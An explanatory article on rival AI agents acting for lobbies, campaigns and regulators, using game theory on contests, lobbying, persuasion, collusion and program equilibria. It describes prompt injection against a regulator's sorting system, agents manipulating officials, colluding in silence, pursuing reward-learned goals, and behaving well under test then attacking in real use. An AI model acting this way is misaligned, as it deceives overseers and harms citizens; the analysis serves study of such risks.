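# Rival AI systems in one political system: coordination failure, manipulation and collusion

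## Several AI systems in one political system: who they act for and how they can fail

Election campaigns, trade associations, ministries and private citizens can all give part of their political work to AI systems. The systems write letters and adverts, answer questions and sort submissions, and some researchers want them to bargain as well. Their users want different things from the same voters and officials, so the systems may work against one another, or together against somebody else. Research on these interactions draws on game theory, computer science and political science.

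Most of these systems are built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call such a system an agent if it repeatedly plans a step, acts through the software tools it has, observes the result and plans again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Here, as in the study, words like "negotiate" and "collude" describe patterns of behaviour and don't imply human-like intent. The same goes for an agent's "goals".

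### Who the principals are, and where their agents meet

The principals, those the AI systems act for, are the usual political actors. Parties and campaigns want votes, and lobby groups want particular rules passed or stopped. Foreign governments sometimes run influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed efforts to change public opinion. Agencies and legislators mostly receive messages from the others, and can use agents to read and summarise them.

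Citizens can also be principals. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 746 people helped draw up a budget for AI safety in three ways: by joining a discussion with AI agents, by having an agent speak for them in a discussion among agents, and by giving their views to a single AI system that then reasoned alone. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) extends the idea to organisations, with "digital twins" that model the political preferences of an individual or an organisation.

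Who gains from political AI agents probably depends on who can afford them. According to *Agentic Inequality* (2025), richer actors could run swarms of agents that flood consultations or mass-produce personalised propaganda, while broad access would let grassroots groups draft proposals and manage campaigns that they could not otherwise staff. The paper discusses these effects as possibilities and does not measure which is larger.

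The agents interact wherever their principals compete. They compete for voters' limited attention and over what chatbots tell people about candidates, since a chatbot that searches the web may draw on text that a campaign's agent wrote. They also interact in public consultations, where a government agency invites comments on a proposed rule, and they could interact when laws are drafted and negotiated. They don't have to exchange messages. For Reid and colleagues, a multi-agent system exists as soon as one agent can affect what another does or knows, and a shared file is enough for that. By this definition, two lobbies' agents that write to the same inbox form a multi-agent system.

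In politics, there is often no one in charge of all the agents at once. A company can redesign or switch off every agent it runs, and organisations that share a platform can agree on rules for it. An election looks more like the open internet, where there may be no common authority at all. But it is still early. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that firms rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, though this finding came from conversations with selected companies and did not cover parties or lobbies.

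### A regulator, two interest groups and three AI systems

Suppose a regulator is considering a new rule. If it passes, group A gains 100 units of money and group B loses 100, so winning is worth 100 units to each. Each group has an AI agent that gathers evidence, drafts submissions and recruits supporters to send in their own. The regulator receives more text than its staff can read, so it uses a third AI system to sort the submissions and decide which ones reach a human.

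The case is invented, but *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) describes the same arrangement in general terms. Writing to an agency used to take effort, which kept the volume within what officials could handle. AI removes the effort, but officials have no more time than before, and many agencies are legally required to process whatever they receive. Each sender does better by sending more, but this slows the channel for everyone, a situation game theorists call a congestion game.

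Sorting by AI reduces the staff's workload but becomes what the draft calls a "high-stakes filter". It excludes real citizens if set too strictly and lets the flood through if set too loosely. Any bias in the system also affects who is heard.

Either group's agent can try to influence the outcome with accurate reasons, and also by manipulation, which means deceiving a target or exploiting its weakness. The target might be an official, a voter or the sorting system itself. An agent can try to manipulate the sorting system through prompt injection, which is text that looks like part of a document but acts as an instruction to the model reading it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* takes prompt injection as its starting point for studying how strategically written text can sway deliberation that runs through AI.

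### Loyal agents of rival people, and agents with goals nobody gave them

Saying that AI systems "want different things" can mean two different situations, which writers on the subject often confuse. In the first, every agent does exactly what its principal asks, and the disagreement is between the people in group A and group B. In the second, an agent works towards something that nobody asked for. For instance, group A's agent might have learned in training that accepted submissions earn reward, and keep filing them after group A would rather settle.

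Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, use self-driving cars to distinguish problems of control from problems of cooperation. It is a control problem if a car takes the motorway when its passenger prefers the coast road, and a cooperation problem if two cars both obey their passengers but jam the same road. Either problem can come from mismatched preferences or from incompetence, so the cause cannot be identified from a bad outcome alone.

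The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better training might stop group A's agent from treating filing as a goal in itself, but it won't resolve the disagreement between A and B. Loyal agents will keep a truce between the two groups, but an agent with a goal of its own might not. Some cases are hard to classify. If A's agent lies to the regulator and wins, whether it was loyal depends on whether A would have approved.

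A group of agents could also have an unwanted goal that none of its members has. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical set of moderation bots on a large social network, each narrowly tasked with raising engagement or filtering out posts that users dislike. Together, the bots might push the politics of all the network's users in one direction. The report acknowledges that this is speculative and gives no example of dangerous collective agency among advanced AI agents. Whether many powerful systems with goals of their own would hold one another in check is a separate debate.

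### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by asking how far the agents' goals overlap and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. It is most likely when a single principal has several agents. For example, a campaign's agents might promise lower taxes in one district and higher spending in the next, and so lose votes in both. To show how miscoordination happens, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on American driving rules for letting an ambulance through and another on Indian ones, which call for pulling over to the opposite side. Although each copy correctly followed its own rules, the pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Hammond and colleagues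 expect such failures to become less common as agents get better at communicating.

There is less reason to expect that of conflict, which arises among agents whose goals differ but still overlap. Conflict here means any outcome for which some alternative would have left at least one party better off and none worse off. War is one example. Another is a race to the bottom on legislation, in which two governments' agents, each trying to attract the same investor, might give up safety standards that both governments would have liked to keep. Conflict in this sense does not require hostility, and it does not include one candidate beating another, because an election must have a loser.

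Collusion is unwanted cooperation, usually secret, between agents that were meant to compete or to check one another, and it harms a third party. Suppose A and B are both established firms. Their agents might stop fighting over the rule and converge on a version that keeps new competitors out, which would harm consumers. Nobody has to intend this, since an agent might learn that colluding is to its advantage. More skilled agents can make both conflict and collusion worse.

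The taxonomy comes mostly from technical researchers and mentions politics only in passing. It also leaves out nearly all the benefits of having many agents, as it acknowledges. Its vocabulary is useful here, but it does not estimate how often each failure occurs.

### Why perfect obedience does not prevent conflict

Back to the regulator. Let each group's agent choose between a small submission, which costs 5 units, and a flood, which costs 25. Equal efforts give each side an even chance, and a flood against a small submission wins five times in six. After costs, the groups can expect these average results, to the nearest unit:

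| | B's agent sends a small submission | B's agent floods |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent sends a small submission | A 45, B 45 | A 12, B 58 |
| A's agent floods | A 58, B 12 | A 25, B 25 |

A's agent serves its principal better by flooding whatever B's agent does, because flooding yields 58 rather than 45 if B's agent holds back, and 25 rather than 12 if B's agent floods too. The same holds for B's agent, so both flood, and each group ends up with 25 instead of 45. The odds of winning are the same as with two small submissions, so the extra 40 units gained neither group anything, and the regulator has much more text to sort.

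Mutual flooding is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Neither agent misunderstood its instructions or pursued a private aim, and a more loyal agent would also have flooded.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the same flood cost 60 units, as it might with human writers, neither agent would choose it, and two small submissions would be the equilibrium. Cheap text is what springs the trap in this example. (How much rivals spend when they can choose any amount is a matter for the theory of contests, which has formulas for it.)

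Sourbut and colleagues prove a more general version. Even if every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and plays perfectly, there are games whose only equilibrium leaves the principals arbitrarily far short of their best joint outcome. The proof does not show that such games are common in politics. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about institutions: a flood of submissions can overwhelm an agency even if every submission is honest and within the rules, so this risk persists however well the models behave.

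Agents might also help their principals out of the trap. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems could search a wider range of settlements than human negotiators manage, monitor whether the parties comply, or mediate. But suppose the two agents settle on small submissions, and each group saves 20 units. The regulator may have been relying on each agent to expose the holes in the other's evidence. If the truce extends to keeping quiet about those holes, it is collusion. The groups would find this hard to detect from inside, because their own accounts would show the same savings either way.

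Seven conditions make failures like these likelier, according to Hammond and colleagues, who do not regard their list as complete. All of them could turn up in the regulator's inbox:

- Information asymmetries: neither group knows what the other would settle for.
- Network effects: one agent's wrong figure spreads as others copy it, or many agents share a flaw because they run on the same underlying model.
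- Selection pressures: groups keep the agents that win and drop the ones that concede.
- Destabilising dynamics: each agent answers the other's volume with more, faster than people can step in.
- Commitment and trust: neither side can prove that it will stop if the other does, and a device that made such promises credible would do the same for threats.
- Emergent agency: the agents together show abilities or goals that none of them has alone.
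- Multi-agent security: a malicious instruction passes from one agent to the next.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory derives behaviour from assumptions about what the players want and know. It can prove that an outcome is possible and identify the quantity the outcome depends on, such as the price of a flood above. It cannot show whether a real lobby faces those payoffs.

Experiments on AI agents put actual models into a game and change one condition at a time, which makes them good for separating causes. But the agents get their "interests" from a paragraph of instructions and have nothing at stake. The models also become outdated quickly. The ambulance test shows how clashing conventions produce failure, but its failure rate is weak evidence of how often the systems of 2026 would fail.

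Simulations that place many such agents in an electorate or a legislature can reveal feedback that no two-player game contains. Hammond and colleagues describe the basic difficulty as making a simulation faithful enough to predict anything while keeping it simple enough to analyse. In politics the weak point is the simulated citizen, because a change in the stated opinion of a language model playing a voter is evidence about the model rather than about real voters.

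Only experiments on people measure whether they change their minds or accept an agent as their representative. These experiments tend to be short, whereas a real voter hears from all sides for months. The study with 746 participants could compare ways of giving input on a budget, but it does not show how a citizen's agent would fare against a well-funded lobby's agent.

Field records involve real stakes and real opponents, but they can't show how the same election would have gone without AI systems. Covert operators hide their work, so investigators see a skewed sample that includes only the cases someone caught. Reid and colleagues add a difficulty specific to interacting agents, that some outcomes have no single point of failure. An investigator might establish that both groups used agents and that the consultation went badly, but still be unable to tell whether the agents were the cause.

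## Theory of rivals competing to influence the same decision-makers

The two groups in the regulator example could send either a small submission or a flood. Real lobbies and campaigns can send any amount, and they can also produce evidence or promise a politician support in return for a policy. Economists modelled all of these situations, mostly before language models existed. Their models differ on whether opposed efforts cancel out, and on who is left worse off if they do. The results apply to AI agents as long as each agent pursues what its principal wants.

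### Tullock's contest

A contest is a game in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize and don't get the spending back. In the version that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, each message works like a lottery ticket. If side 1 sends x₁ messages and side 2 sends x₂, side 1 wins with probability

x₁ / (x₁ + x₂).

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, uses this formula for two parties that buy advertising to win office. Let the prize be worth V to each side, and let one message cost c₁ for side 1 and c₂ for side 2. Side 1 then expects to gain V x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − c₁x₁. It does best to keep adding messages until the next one costs exactly as much as it adds to expected winnings, and the same goes for side 2. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

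V x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₁ and V x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₂.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives c₁x₁ = c₂x₂, so both sides spend the same amount of money even if their costs differ. Substituting this back gives the equilibrium:

- Side 1's chance of winning is c₂ / (c₁ + c₂).
- Each side spends V c₁c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)².

For groups A and B, with a prize of 100, the formulas produce these results, rounded to the nearest unit:

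| Cost per message (A, B) | Messages (A, B) | Spending by each group | A's chance of winning | Expected gain after costs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25 and 25 | 25 | 1 in 2 | 25 and 25 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50 and 50 | 25 | 1 in 2 | 25 and 25 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 44 and 22 | 22 | 2 in 3 | 44 and 11 |

When the groups' costs are equal, their efforts have no net effect on the decision, but together they have spent 50 units on a prize worth 100.

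The second row, the important one for AI, shows that halving the cost of a message for both groups doubles the number of messages and saves neither group any money. In the earlier example, a flood was worthwhile only if it was cheap, because the groups could choose between only two sizes of submission. If they can choose any amount, they use the lower price to send more. The outcome changes only if just one group gets cheaper messages, as in the third row.

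Unlike cheaper messages, cheaper entry can raise total spending on messages by bringing in more groups. According to Corchón's formulas, n equal rivals together spend V(n − 1)/n on messages, and each can expect V/n² after paying for its own. If V is 100, two groups spend 50 in total and can expect 25 each, while five spend 80 and can expect 4 each. Suppose that taking part also requires a fixed outlay on staff and expertise. If the outlay is 20, only two groups can take part without expecting a loss. If AI agents reduce it to 3, five can, and total spending on messages rises from 50 to 80.

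The regulator can reduce the spending by giving less weight to the volume of messages. In a common variant of the formula, the two sides' messages enter as x₁ʳ and x₂ʳ, where r measures how much volume matters. For values of r up to 1, spending is proportional to r. If the regulator removes duplicates and reads for content, so that r falls from 1 to 0.2, each group spends 5 instead of 25 and the odds stay even.

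These results all depend on the lottery formula, which is an assumption about how decisions respond to effort. The formula follows from a short list of axioms. One axiom, which Corchón considers debatable, is that if one contender drops out, the relative chances of the others must stay the same. He gives the example of a three-team league in which one team's withdrawal raises another's chance of winning the title from 50% to 100%. The formula is therefore more reliable for two lobbies than for an election with many candidates.

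### Common agency: lobbies that bid for a policy

In a contest, lobbies spend resources even if they lose. But a lobby can instead offer to help with a politician's next campaign only if she adopts the policy it wants. When several lobbies make such offers to the same politician, economists call it common agency, because several principals (the lobbies) are trying to steer one agent. "Agent" here means the politician, not an AI agent.

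Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, provided the basic model, an auction in which each bidder states how much it would pay for each action the auctioneer might take. They showed that, if everyone knows everyone's preferences, a plausible class of equilibria always leads to an efficient action. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, applied the idea to tariffs. In their model, industry lobbies offer politicians contributions that depend on trade policy, and the politicians care about both the contributions and voters' welfare.

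A small example shows what happens when the lobbies are evenly matched. A politician can choose a strict rule, a compromise or a weak rule. The numbers are invented, and they express everyone's preferences in money:

| | Value to A | Value to B | Value to the politician | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Compromise | 60 | 60 | 20 | 140 |
| Weak rule | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

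Without lobbying, the politician picks the compromise. If only A lobbies, it can get the strict rule by paying the politician 20, which makes up for what the politician loses by choosing that rule. A then keeps 80 and B gets nothing, so B has to make offers as well.

In equilibrium, each lobby offers 60 for its favourite rule and 20 for the compromise. The politician then gets 60 whatever she chooses. An extreme rule brings her 60 from one lobby, while the compromise brings 20 from each lobby and is worth another 20 to her in itself. A small extra inducement breaks the tie in favour of the compromise. If A withdrew its 20, she would choose an extreme rule, and A would end up with 40 at best, no more than it has now.

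The policy is the same as it would have been without lobbying, but each lobby ends up with 40 instead of 60. Their efforts cancel out, as in a contest, but the money goes to the politician instead of being spent on messages. Neither lobby will stop alone, because it would then get nothing. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1996), in *Common Agency and Coordination*, found the same prisoners' dilemma among lobbies that compete for direct transfers from the government, and in their model the government captures the whole potential gain. They suggest that lobbies would agree not to ask for such transfers if they could keep the agreement. The theory of repeated play addresses whether rivals can do so.

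Citizens without a lobby do worse. A fourth option could be a rule that keeps new firms out of the market. It is worth 75 to each lobby and nothing to the politician, and it costs consumers 60. The total for the lobbies and the politician is 150, more than the compromise's 140, so the rule wins. Each lobby pays 25 for it and keeps 50. But the lobbies and consumers together get 90, compared with 120 under the compromise. "Efficient" in Bernheim and Whinston's result means best for the bidders and the politician. The lobbies did not collude, since each bid only for itself.

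For tariffs, the model gives an exact formula, which Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in an empirical study also called *Protection for Sale*, tested on American data:

t / (1 + t) = (I − α) / (β/(1 − β) + α) × z / e.

Here t is the tariff on an industry's product as a share of the world price. I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't, α is the share of the population that belongs to some lobby, and β is the weight the government puts on welfare, between 0 and 1. The ratio of domestic output to imports is z, and e measures how strongly imports respond to price.

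If half the population belongs to lobbies and β is 0.5, the political part of the formula is +1/3 for an industry with a lobby and −1/3 for one without. A negative tariff subsidises the imports that compete with the unorganised industry. If every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, the political part is zero and the model predicts free trade. In principle, AI agents that made it easy for everyone to organise could bring policy closer to the general interest, but members would still need something to offer the politician.

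Lobbying seems to have moved American trade policy only a little. Goldberg and Maggi used the pattern of non-tariff barriers in 1983 to estimate β, the government's weight on welfare, at about 0.98, which leaves 0.02 for contributions. At that value, with half the population organised, the political part of the formula is about plus or minus 0.01. They could still reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare. This evidence covers one policy area in one year. The theory's harshest prediction is that unorganised industries face import subsidies and export taxes, and Ethier, a critic of the theory, points out that the supportive studies did not test it.

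The set-up is also artificial. Song (2008), in a third paper called *Protection for Sale*, objects that the set-up gives lobbies full power over the agenda, has them quote a price for every possible policy, and leaves out the legislative process. This is a guess, but AI agents might make the second assumption more realistic, since an agent could put a value on hundreds of drafts of a bill.

A later version of the model, in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (Grossman and Helpman, 2000), includes voters. Two parties can spend contributions on advertising to win over impressionable voters, while knowledgeable voters judge the platforms. Interest groups typically give to both parties. When campaign spending sways impressionable voters more easily, the parties give more weight to contributions and less to the welfare of knowledgeable voters. If AI made campaign spending more persuasive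 for both parties equally, both platforms would move towards the donors, even if neither party gained votes. Measuring how much AI persuades real voters requires experiments on people.

### Competition in persuasion

In the first two models the decision-maker learns nothing from the rivals, but their opposition can be useful if they supply evidence. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) studies senders who try to influence a decision by choosing which studies to run. A sender can design a study to suit itself, but the decision-maker sees both the design and the true result.

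Suppose that 30 of every 100 proposed rules do more good than harm. The regulator can't tell which, and adopts a rule only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. Without evidence it adopts none. Group A wants every rule adopted, so its AI agent designs a study that comes out favourable for all 30 good rules and also for 30 of the 70 bad ones. The regulator knows how the study works, and knows that a favourable result means an even chance. That is just enough, so it adopts 60 rules, half of them bad. (The numbers come from an earlier example by Kamenica and Gentzkow, about a prosecutor and a judge.)

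Now suppose group B, which wants every rule rejected, runs its own tests. The 60 rules with favourable results are only just acceptable, so any further test that raises a little doubt about most of them gets those rejected. A then has a reason to test the rejected rules again, since some might turn out to be good. As long as the regulator is unsure about a rule, one group gains from more evidence. That group is A if the regulator is leaning towards rejection and B if it is leaning towards approval. Testing stops only when the regulator knows the truth and adopts only the 30 good rules. The two groups' tests add up to full information instead of cancelling out, although neither group wanted that.

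Gentzkow and Kamenica found that competition can raise or lower the amount of information revealed, depending on one condition. Whatever the others do, each sender must be able to bring about on its own any more informative result that the senders could produce together. If this condition holds, rivals never reveal strictly less than they would if they chose their studies jointly, but if it fails, they do reveal strictly less for some preferences. The same condition determines whether adding a sender can reduce the information revealed.

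In the example, B must be able to test exactly the rules for which A's study was favourable. It can't if A keeps its data secret, or if B can only run a separate study on a fresh sample. An AI agent could make reanalysing published data much less work for B, but it doesn't help with data that A never published.

Li and Norman (2018), in *On Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Senders*, used counterexamples to show that an extra sender can reduce information if the senders take turns, cannot tie their tests to one another's results, or choose among study designs at random. Turn-taking is the case closest to a consultation with a round of replies. Suppose A has a partial finding that would help its case. Once the finding is public, a third group might have reason to publish the rest of the evidence, which would hurt A. A may therefore stay silent, and the regulator learns less than if A had been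 the only sender.

The result depends on the regulator being able to assume that a study found what its sponsor reports, and fabrication makes that assumption unsafe. If both groups' agents can invent data without expense, effort or detection, A reports a favourable finding for every rule and B an unfavourable one. The regulator sees the same pair of reports whether a rule is good or bad, so it still thinks that 30 rules in 100 are good and rejects all 100. B gets everything it wanted, because the regulator would have rejected the rules without evidence, and the 30 good rules are lost. If inventing evidence takes money or effort, or the regulator sometimes catches it, the reports can still carry some information.

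A biased party's claim can be informative even without evidence. Grossman and Helpman studied interest groups' endorsements of candidates. If a group can gain only at other voters' expense, its endorsement has no effect on the election, because non-members take it as a reason to vote the other way. If the group's interests partly overlap with those of other voters, the endorsed candidate gains more votes among members than they lose among non-members.

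### Unequal access to good agents

*Agentic Inequality*, which discusses AI agents that flood consultations, separates three kinds of advantage: having an agent at all, having a better one and having more of them. In Tullock's contest, a better agent works like a lower cost, because both increase the influence a group gets for its money. If A's agent is four times as cost-effective as B's, A wins four times in five and each group spends 16. If it is ten times as cost-effective, A wins ten times in eleven and each group spends about 8. Spending falls as the gap widens because the weaker group has less reason to compete and the stronger group can win with less. A regulator might therefore mistake a drop in lobbying for an easing of the conflict.

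A biased sorting system has the same effect. If both groups face equal costs but the system gives A's messages four times the weight of B's, A again wins four times in five and each group again spends 16.

Third parties can drop out of a contest entirely when their rivals' costs fall. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) derives the equilibrium for contests with any number of players. When three players value the prize equally, the one with the highest cost stays out if its cost is at least the sum of the other two. Suppose each message costs A and B 1, and costs a citizens' group, which writes by hand, 1.5. The citizens take part and win one time in seven. If AI agents then cut A's and B's costs to 0.5 each, the citizens' unchanged cost exceeds the sum of the other two, so their best choice is to send nothing.

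*Agentic Inequality* discusses guaranteeing everyone an adequate agent, even if some people can buy better ones. In this example, an agent that lowered the citizens' cost to 0.8 would bring them back into the contest, but with only a one-in-nine chance of winning.

Large groups might lose their advantage over small ones if AI agents write the letters, even if both have equal access to the agents. When members contribute voluntarily, each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Corchón shows that a large group can still put in more total effort than a small one if each further letter is more of a burden than the last, because it spreads the letters over more people. For instance, if the burden of a letter grows in proportion to the number a member has already written, a group a hundred times larger than its rival wins ten times in eleven. If every letter takes the same effort, as it roughly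 would with an AI agent, the total doesn't depend on group size and the odds are even. This assumes that every member values the outcome equally and that sharing the benefit doesn't reduce it, as with a law that applies to everyone.

*Agentic Inequality* notes that the returns from adding agents can diminish sharply when the agents are very alike. Agents on the same side can also fail to coordinate. Suppose A and B have equal costs again, but A splits its campaign between two agents and rewards each for its own share of the success. By Díaz-García and colleagues' formula, each of the three agents spends 22. A wins two times in three but spends 44, so it expects to keep 22, compared with 25 if it had used a single agent.

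### Limited attention

None of the three models limits how much the decision-maker can read. With such a limit, a large volume of material does harm even if the two sides are perfectly matched.

Suppose each group has ten documents with new evidence, and everything else it sends is filler. The regulator can read 20 documents and picks them at random. When messages cost 1 each, 50 documents arrive, and on average 8 of the 20 it reads contain evidence. When the cost halves for both groups, 100 documents arrive and the average drops to 4. The groups spend as much as before and their odds are still even, but the regulator decides with half the evidence, which harms everyone who depends on a good decision.

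This also weakens the case for competition in persuasion, because a rival's correction doesn't help if nobody reads it. A sorting system that reliably recognised new evidence would solve the problem, but the groups would have a reason to make their filler look like evidence.

*Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) reviews models in which policymakers are short of time. In some, groups pay for the chance to be heard, or competition for access distorts which issues get attention. In others, groups lend the policymaker resources, which eases the shortage and gives the groups influence. An AI tool that a lobby offered free to an overworked agency would be a resource of this kind.

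In Groll and O'Halloran's model, a single industry lobbies an agency that finds the lobbying burdensome. If the agency has enough discretion, the rule's strictness equals the agency's preferred level minus β/(2α), where β is the burden on the agency of each unit of lobbying and α reflects what lobbying costs the industry. Suppose the agency prefers a strictness of 10 and β is 4. When α is 1, the strictness is 8 and the industry puts in 8 units of effort. When α is 0.5, strictness falls to 6 and effort rises to 12. When α is 0.2, the agency gives up in advance and sets strictness at zero, so the industry makes no effort and a count of submissions would show no lobbying. The model has no rival lobby. A rival that pushed equally hard for strictness might offset the pressure on the rule, but the agency would bear the burden of both.

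## Theory of collusion and instability among rivals

The models so far treat each contest as a single event. But the same parties and lobbies meet repeatedly, and an agent that will face the same rival again has a reason to hold back. The theory of repeated games gives the conditions under which such restraint lasts, and they are the same whether the restraint helps or harms voters. When three or more agents decide by majority vote, agreements face a different problem, because an agent outside an agreement can usually break it up by offering some of its members a better deal.

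### Restraint backed by retaliation

Two campaigns each have an AI agent that chooses in every round whether to hold back or attack. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both attack, each gets 1. An agent that attacks while the other holds back gets 5, and its rival gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the flooding game between groups A and B, so if they play only one round, both attack.

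Now let the game continue with no known end, and let each agent hold back until the other attacks, then attack forever. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. Permanent restraint is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

An agent that breaks the truce gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

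δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The same reasoning applies to a price cartel. Let n sellers share a profit of M equally in each round. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly all of M once, and then a price war reduces everyone's profit to zero. Loyalty is worth (M/n) / (1 − δ), so the cartel holds if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.875 for eight. Eight sellers need more patience because each earns only an eighth of the profit by staying loyal but could take nearly all of it once by cheating.

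A truce between rival campaigns is hard to sustain because an election campaign has a known last day. Neither agent faces retaliation for attacking on that day, so both attack. Both can foresee this the day before, so they gain nothing by holding back then and attack that day too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the truce fails from the start. In this model, a truce between campaigns needs something that continues after polling day, such as the next election between the same parties.

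### When a truce becomes collusion

Whether restraint is welcome depends on what the agents are holding back. If an attack means spreading an invented scandal about the other candidate, voters lose nothing from a truce in which both agents stop, and they have fewer false claims to sort through.

Suppose instead that both parties, when in office, ignored a growing shortfall in the state pension fund. Either could win votes by raising the issue first and blaming the other, but both would suffer if it dominated the campaign. The payoffs could again be 5, 3, 1 and 0, which would again give a threshold of 0.5. But this time the agents' silence keeps voters from hearing about an issue they needed to hear about. This is collusion, like the two groups' silence about the weaknesses in each other's evidence.

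A pact against all negative advertising is harder to classify, because some negative advertising is true. It helps to compare what voters learn under the pact with what they would have learned if the rivals had competed. A need for secrecy also suggests collusion. Parties can announce a pact against fake videos, and announcing it helps to enforce it, but a pact of silence about pensions fails if voters hear of it. It also fails if a small party or a newspaper with a large enough audience raises the issue.

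Rivals can collude without communicating. Hammond and colleagues describe the usual distinction between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they don't. They expect this distinction to be less clear for AI agents, which may communicate in ways unlike ours, or act alike because their behavior has a common cause. Some pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high, and a law that requires proof of an agreement could miss such cases.

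### Faster rounds and shared models

AI agents can make restraint easier to sustain because they respond to each other faster than campaign staff can. A surprise attack benefits the attacker only until the rival responds. Suppose a campaign values a payoff a month away at 40% of the same payoff today. If the rivals respond to each other once a month, the discount factor δ is 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5, and the truce fails. If their agents respond daily, δ is about 0.97 per round and the truce holds. The threshold stays at 0.5 because each payoff shrinks in proportion to the length of the round. A δ of 0.97 would also sustain a cartel of eight. But faster responses don't keep a truce from unravelling when the rivals know which day is the last.

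Rival campaigns might also rent the same language model. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument, which some decision theorists accept, that an agent should cooperate with a near-copy of itself even if they meet only once, because the copy will probably make the same choice. In the campaign game, let p be the chance that the rival chooses the same action, whichever action that is. Restraint then gives 3p on average, and attack gives p + 5(1 − p). Restraint has the higher average if p is above 5/7, about 71%.

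Other theorists reject this calculation because choosing restraint doesn't cause the rival to choose it, and attacking still gives a better result whatever the rival does. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that the case closely resembles Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to act on what a choice reveals or only on what it causes. In practice, p might also be well below 71%, because two campaigns that rent the same model will give it opposite instructions.

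### Agents that read each other's code

Unlike campaign managers, who can't inspect each other's intentions, programs can in principle read each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one. The standard example is a program that holds back if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise attacks. If both campaigns submit it, each gets 3. A campaign that submits anything else is attacked and gets at most 1. Restraint is therefore stable even in a single round, when neither campaign can retaliate later.

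Programs of this kind can sustain many outcomes besides mutual restraint, as Tennenholtz showed by proving a folk theorem. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the theorem means that a single round can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Supporting that range of outcomes normally takes repeated play, and some of them are bad for voters.

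Comparing code for an exact match is fragile, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an agent written in C++ and one written in Python will attack each other even if they would otherwise behave identically. A more robust program attacks unless it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program won't attack it. This looks circular when two copies meet, since each would have to prove what the other will do after trying to prove the same thing.

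Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves the circularity. If a system can prove that a claim would be true if it were provable, it can prove the claim. Here the claim is that both copies hold back. If a short enough proof of it existed, both would find the proof and hold back, which would make the claim true. By the theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and both copies hold back as long as they can search through long enough proofs.

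In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) found that two copies of the opposite program, which holds back unless it can prove that the other will attack, attack each other. A proof that both attack would make both attack, so the same theorem implies that they do. They also settled an open question about what happens when this seemingly more trusting program meets the suspicious one, which holds back only if it can prove that its rival will too. Swapping "hold back" and "attack" throughout either program produces the other, so the two must act in opposite ways. The suspicious program would hold back only if its rival did too, so it must attack while the trusting program holds back and loses.

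Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that holds back with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. The simulated opponent may start its own simulation, but eventually one of the programs holds back without simulating, which ends the chain. With three players, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is nearly two when ε is small, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

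All of this assumes that each agent sees exactly what its rival will run. Duclaux and colleagues weaken this assumption by giving each program only probabilities about which program it faces. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game without code reading, so both campaigns attack. The result covers equilibria in which players don't choose programs at random. For example, a rival's agent could behave well in all thousand situations a campaign tests it on, then attack in the first real one. The same problem arises if a campaign publishes one program and runs another.

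Between these extremes, Duclaux and colleagues calculated the outcomes for a set of eight programs. More transparency generally raised both the highest level of cooperation an equilibrium could support and the level that emerged when successful programs became more common over time. The exceptions were narrow ranges where transparency was low. The results depend on which programs are in the set.

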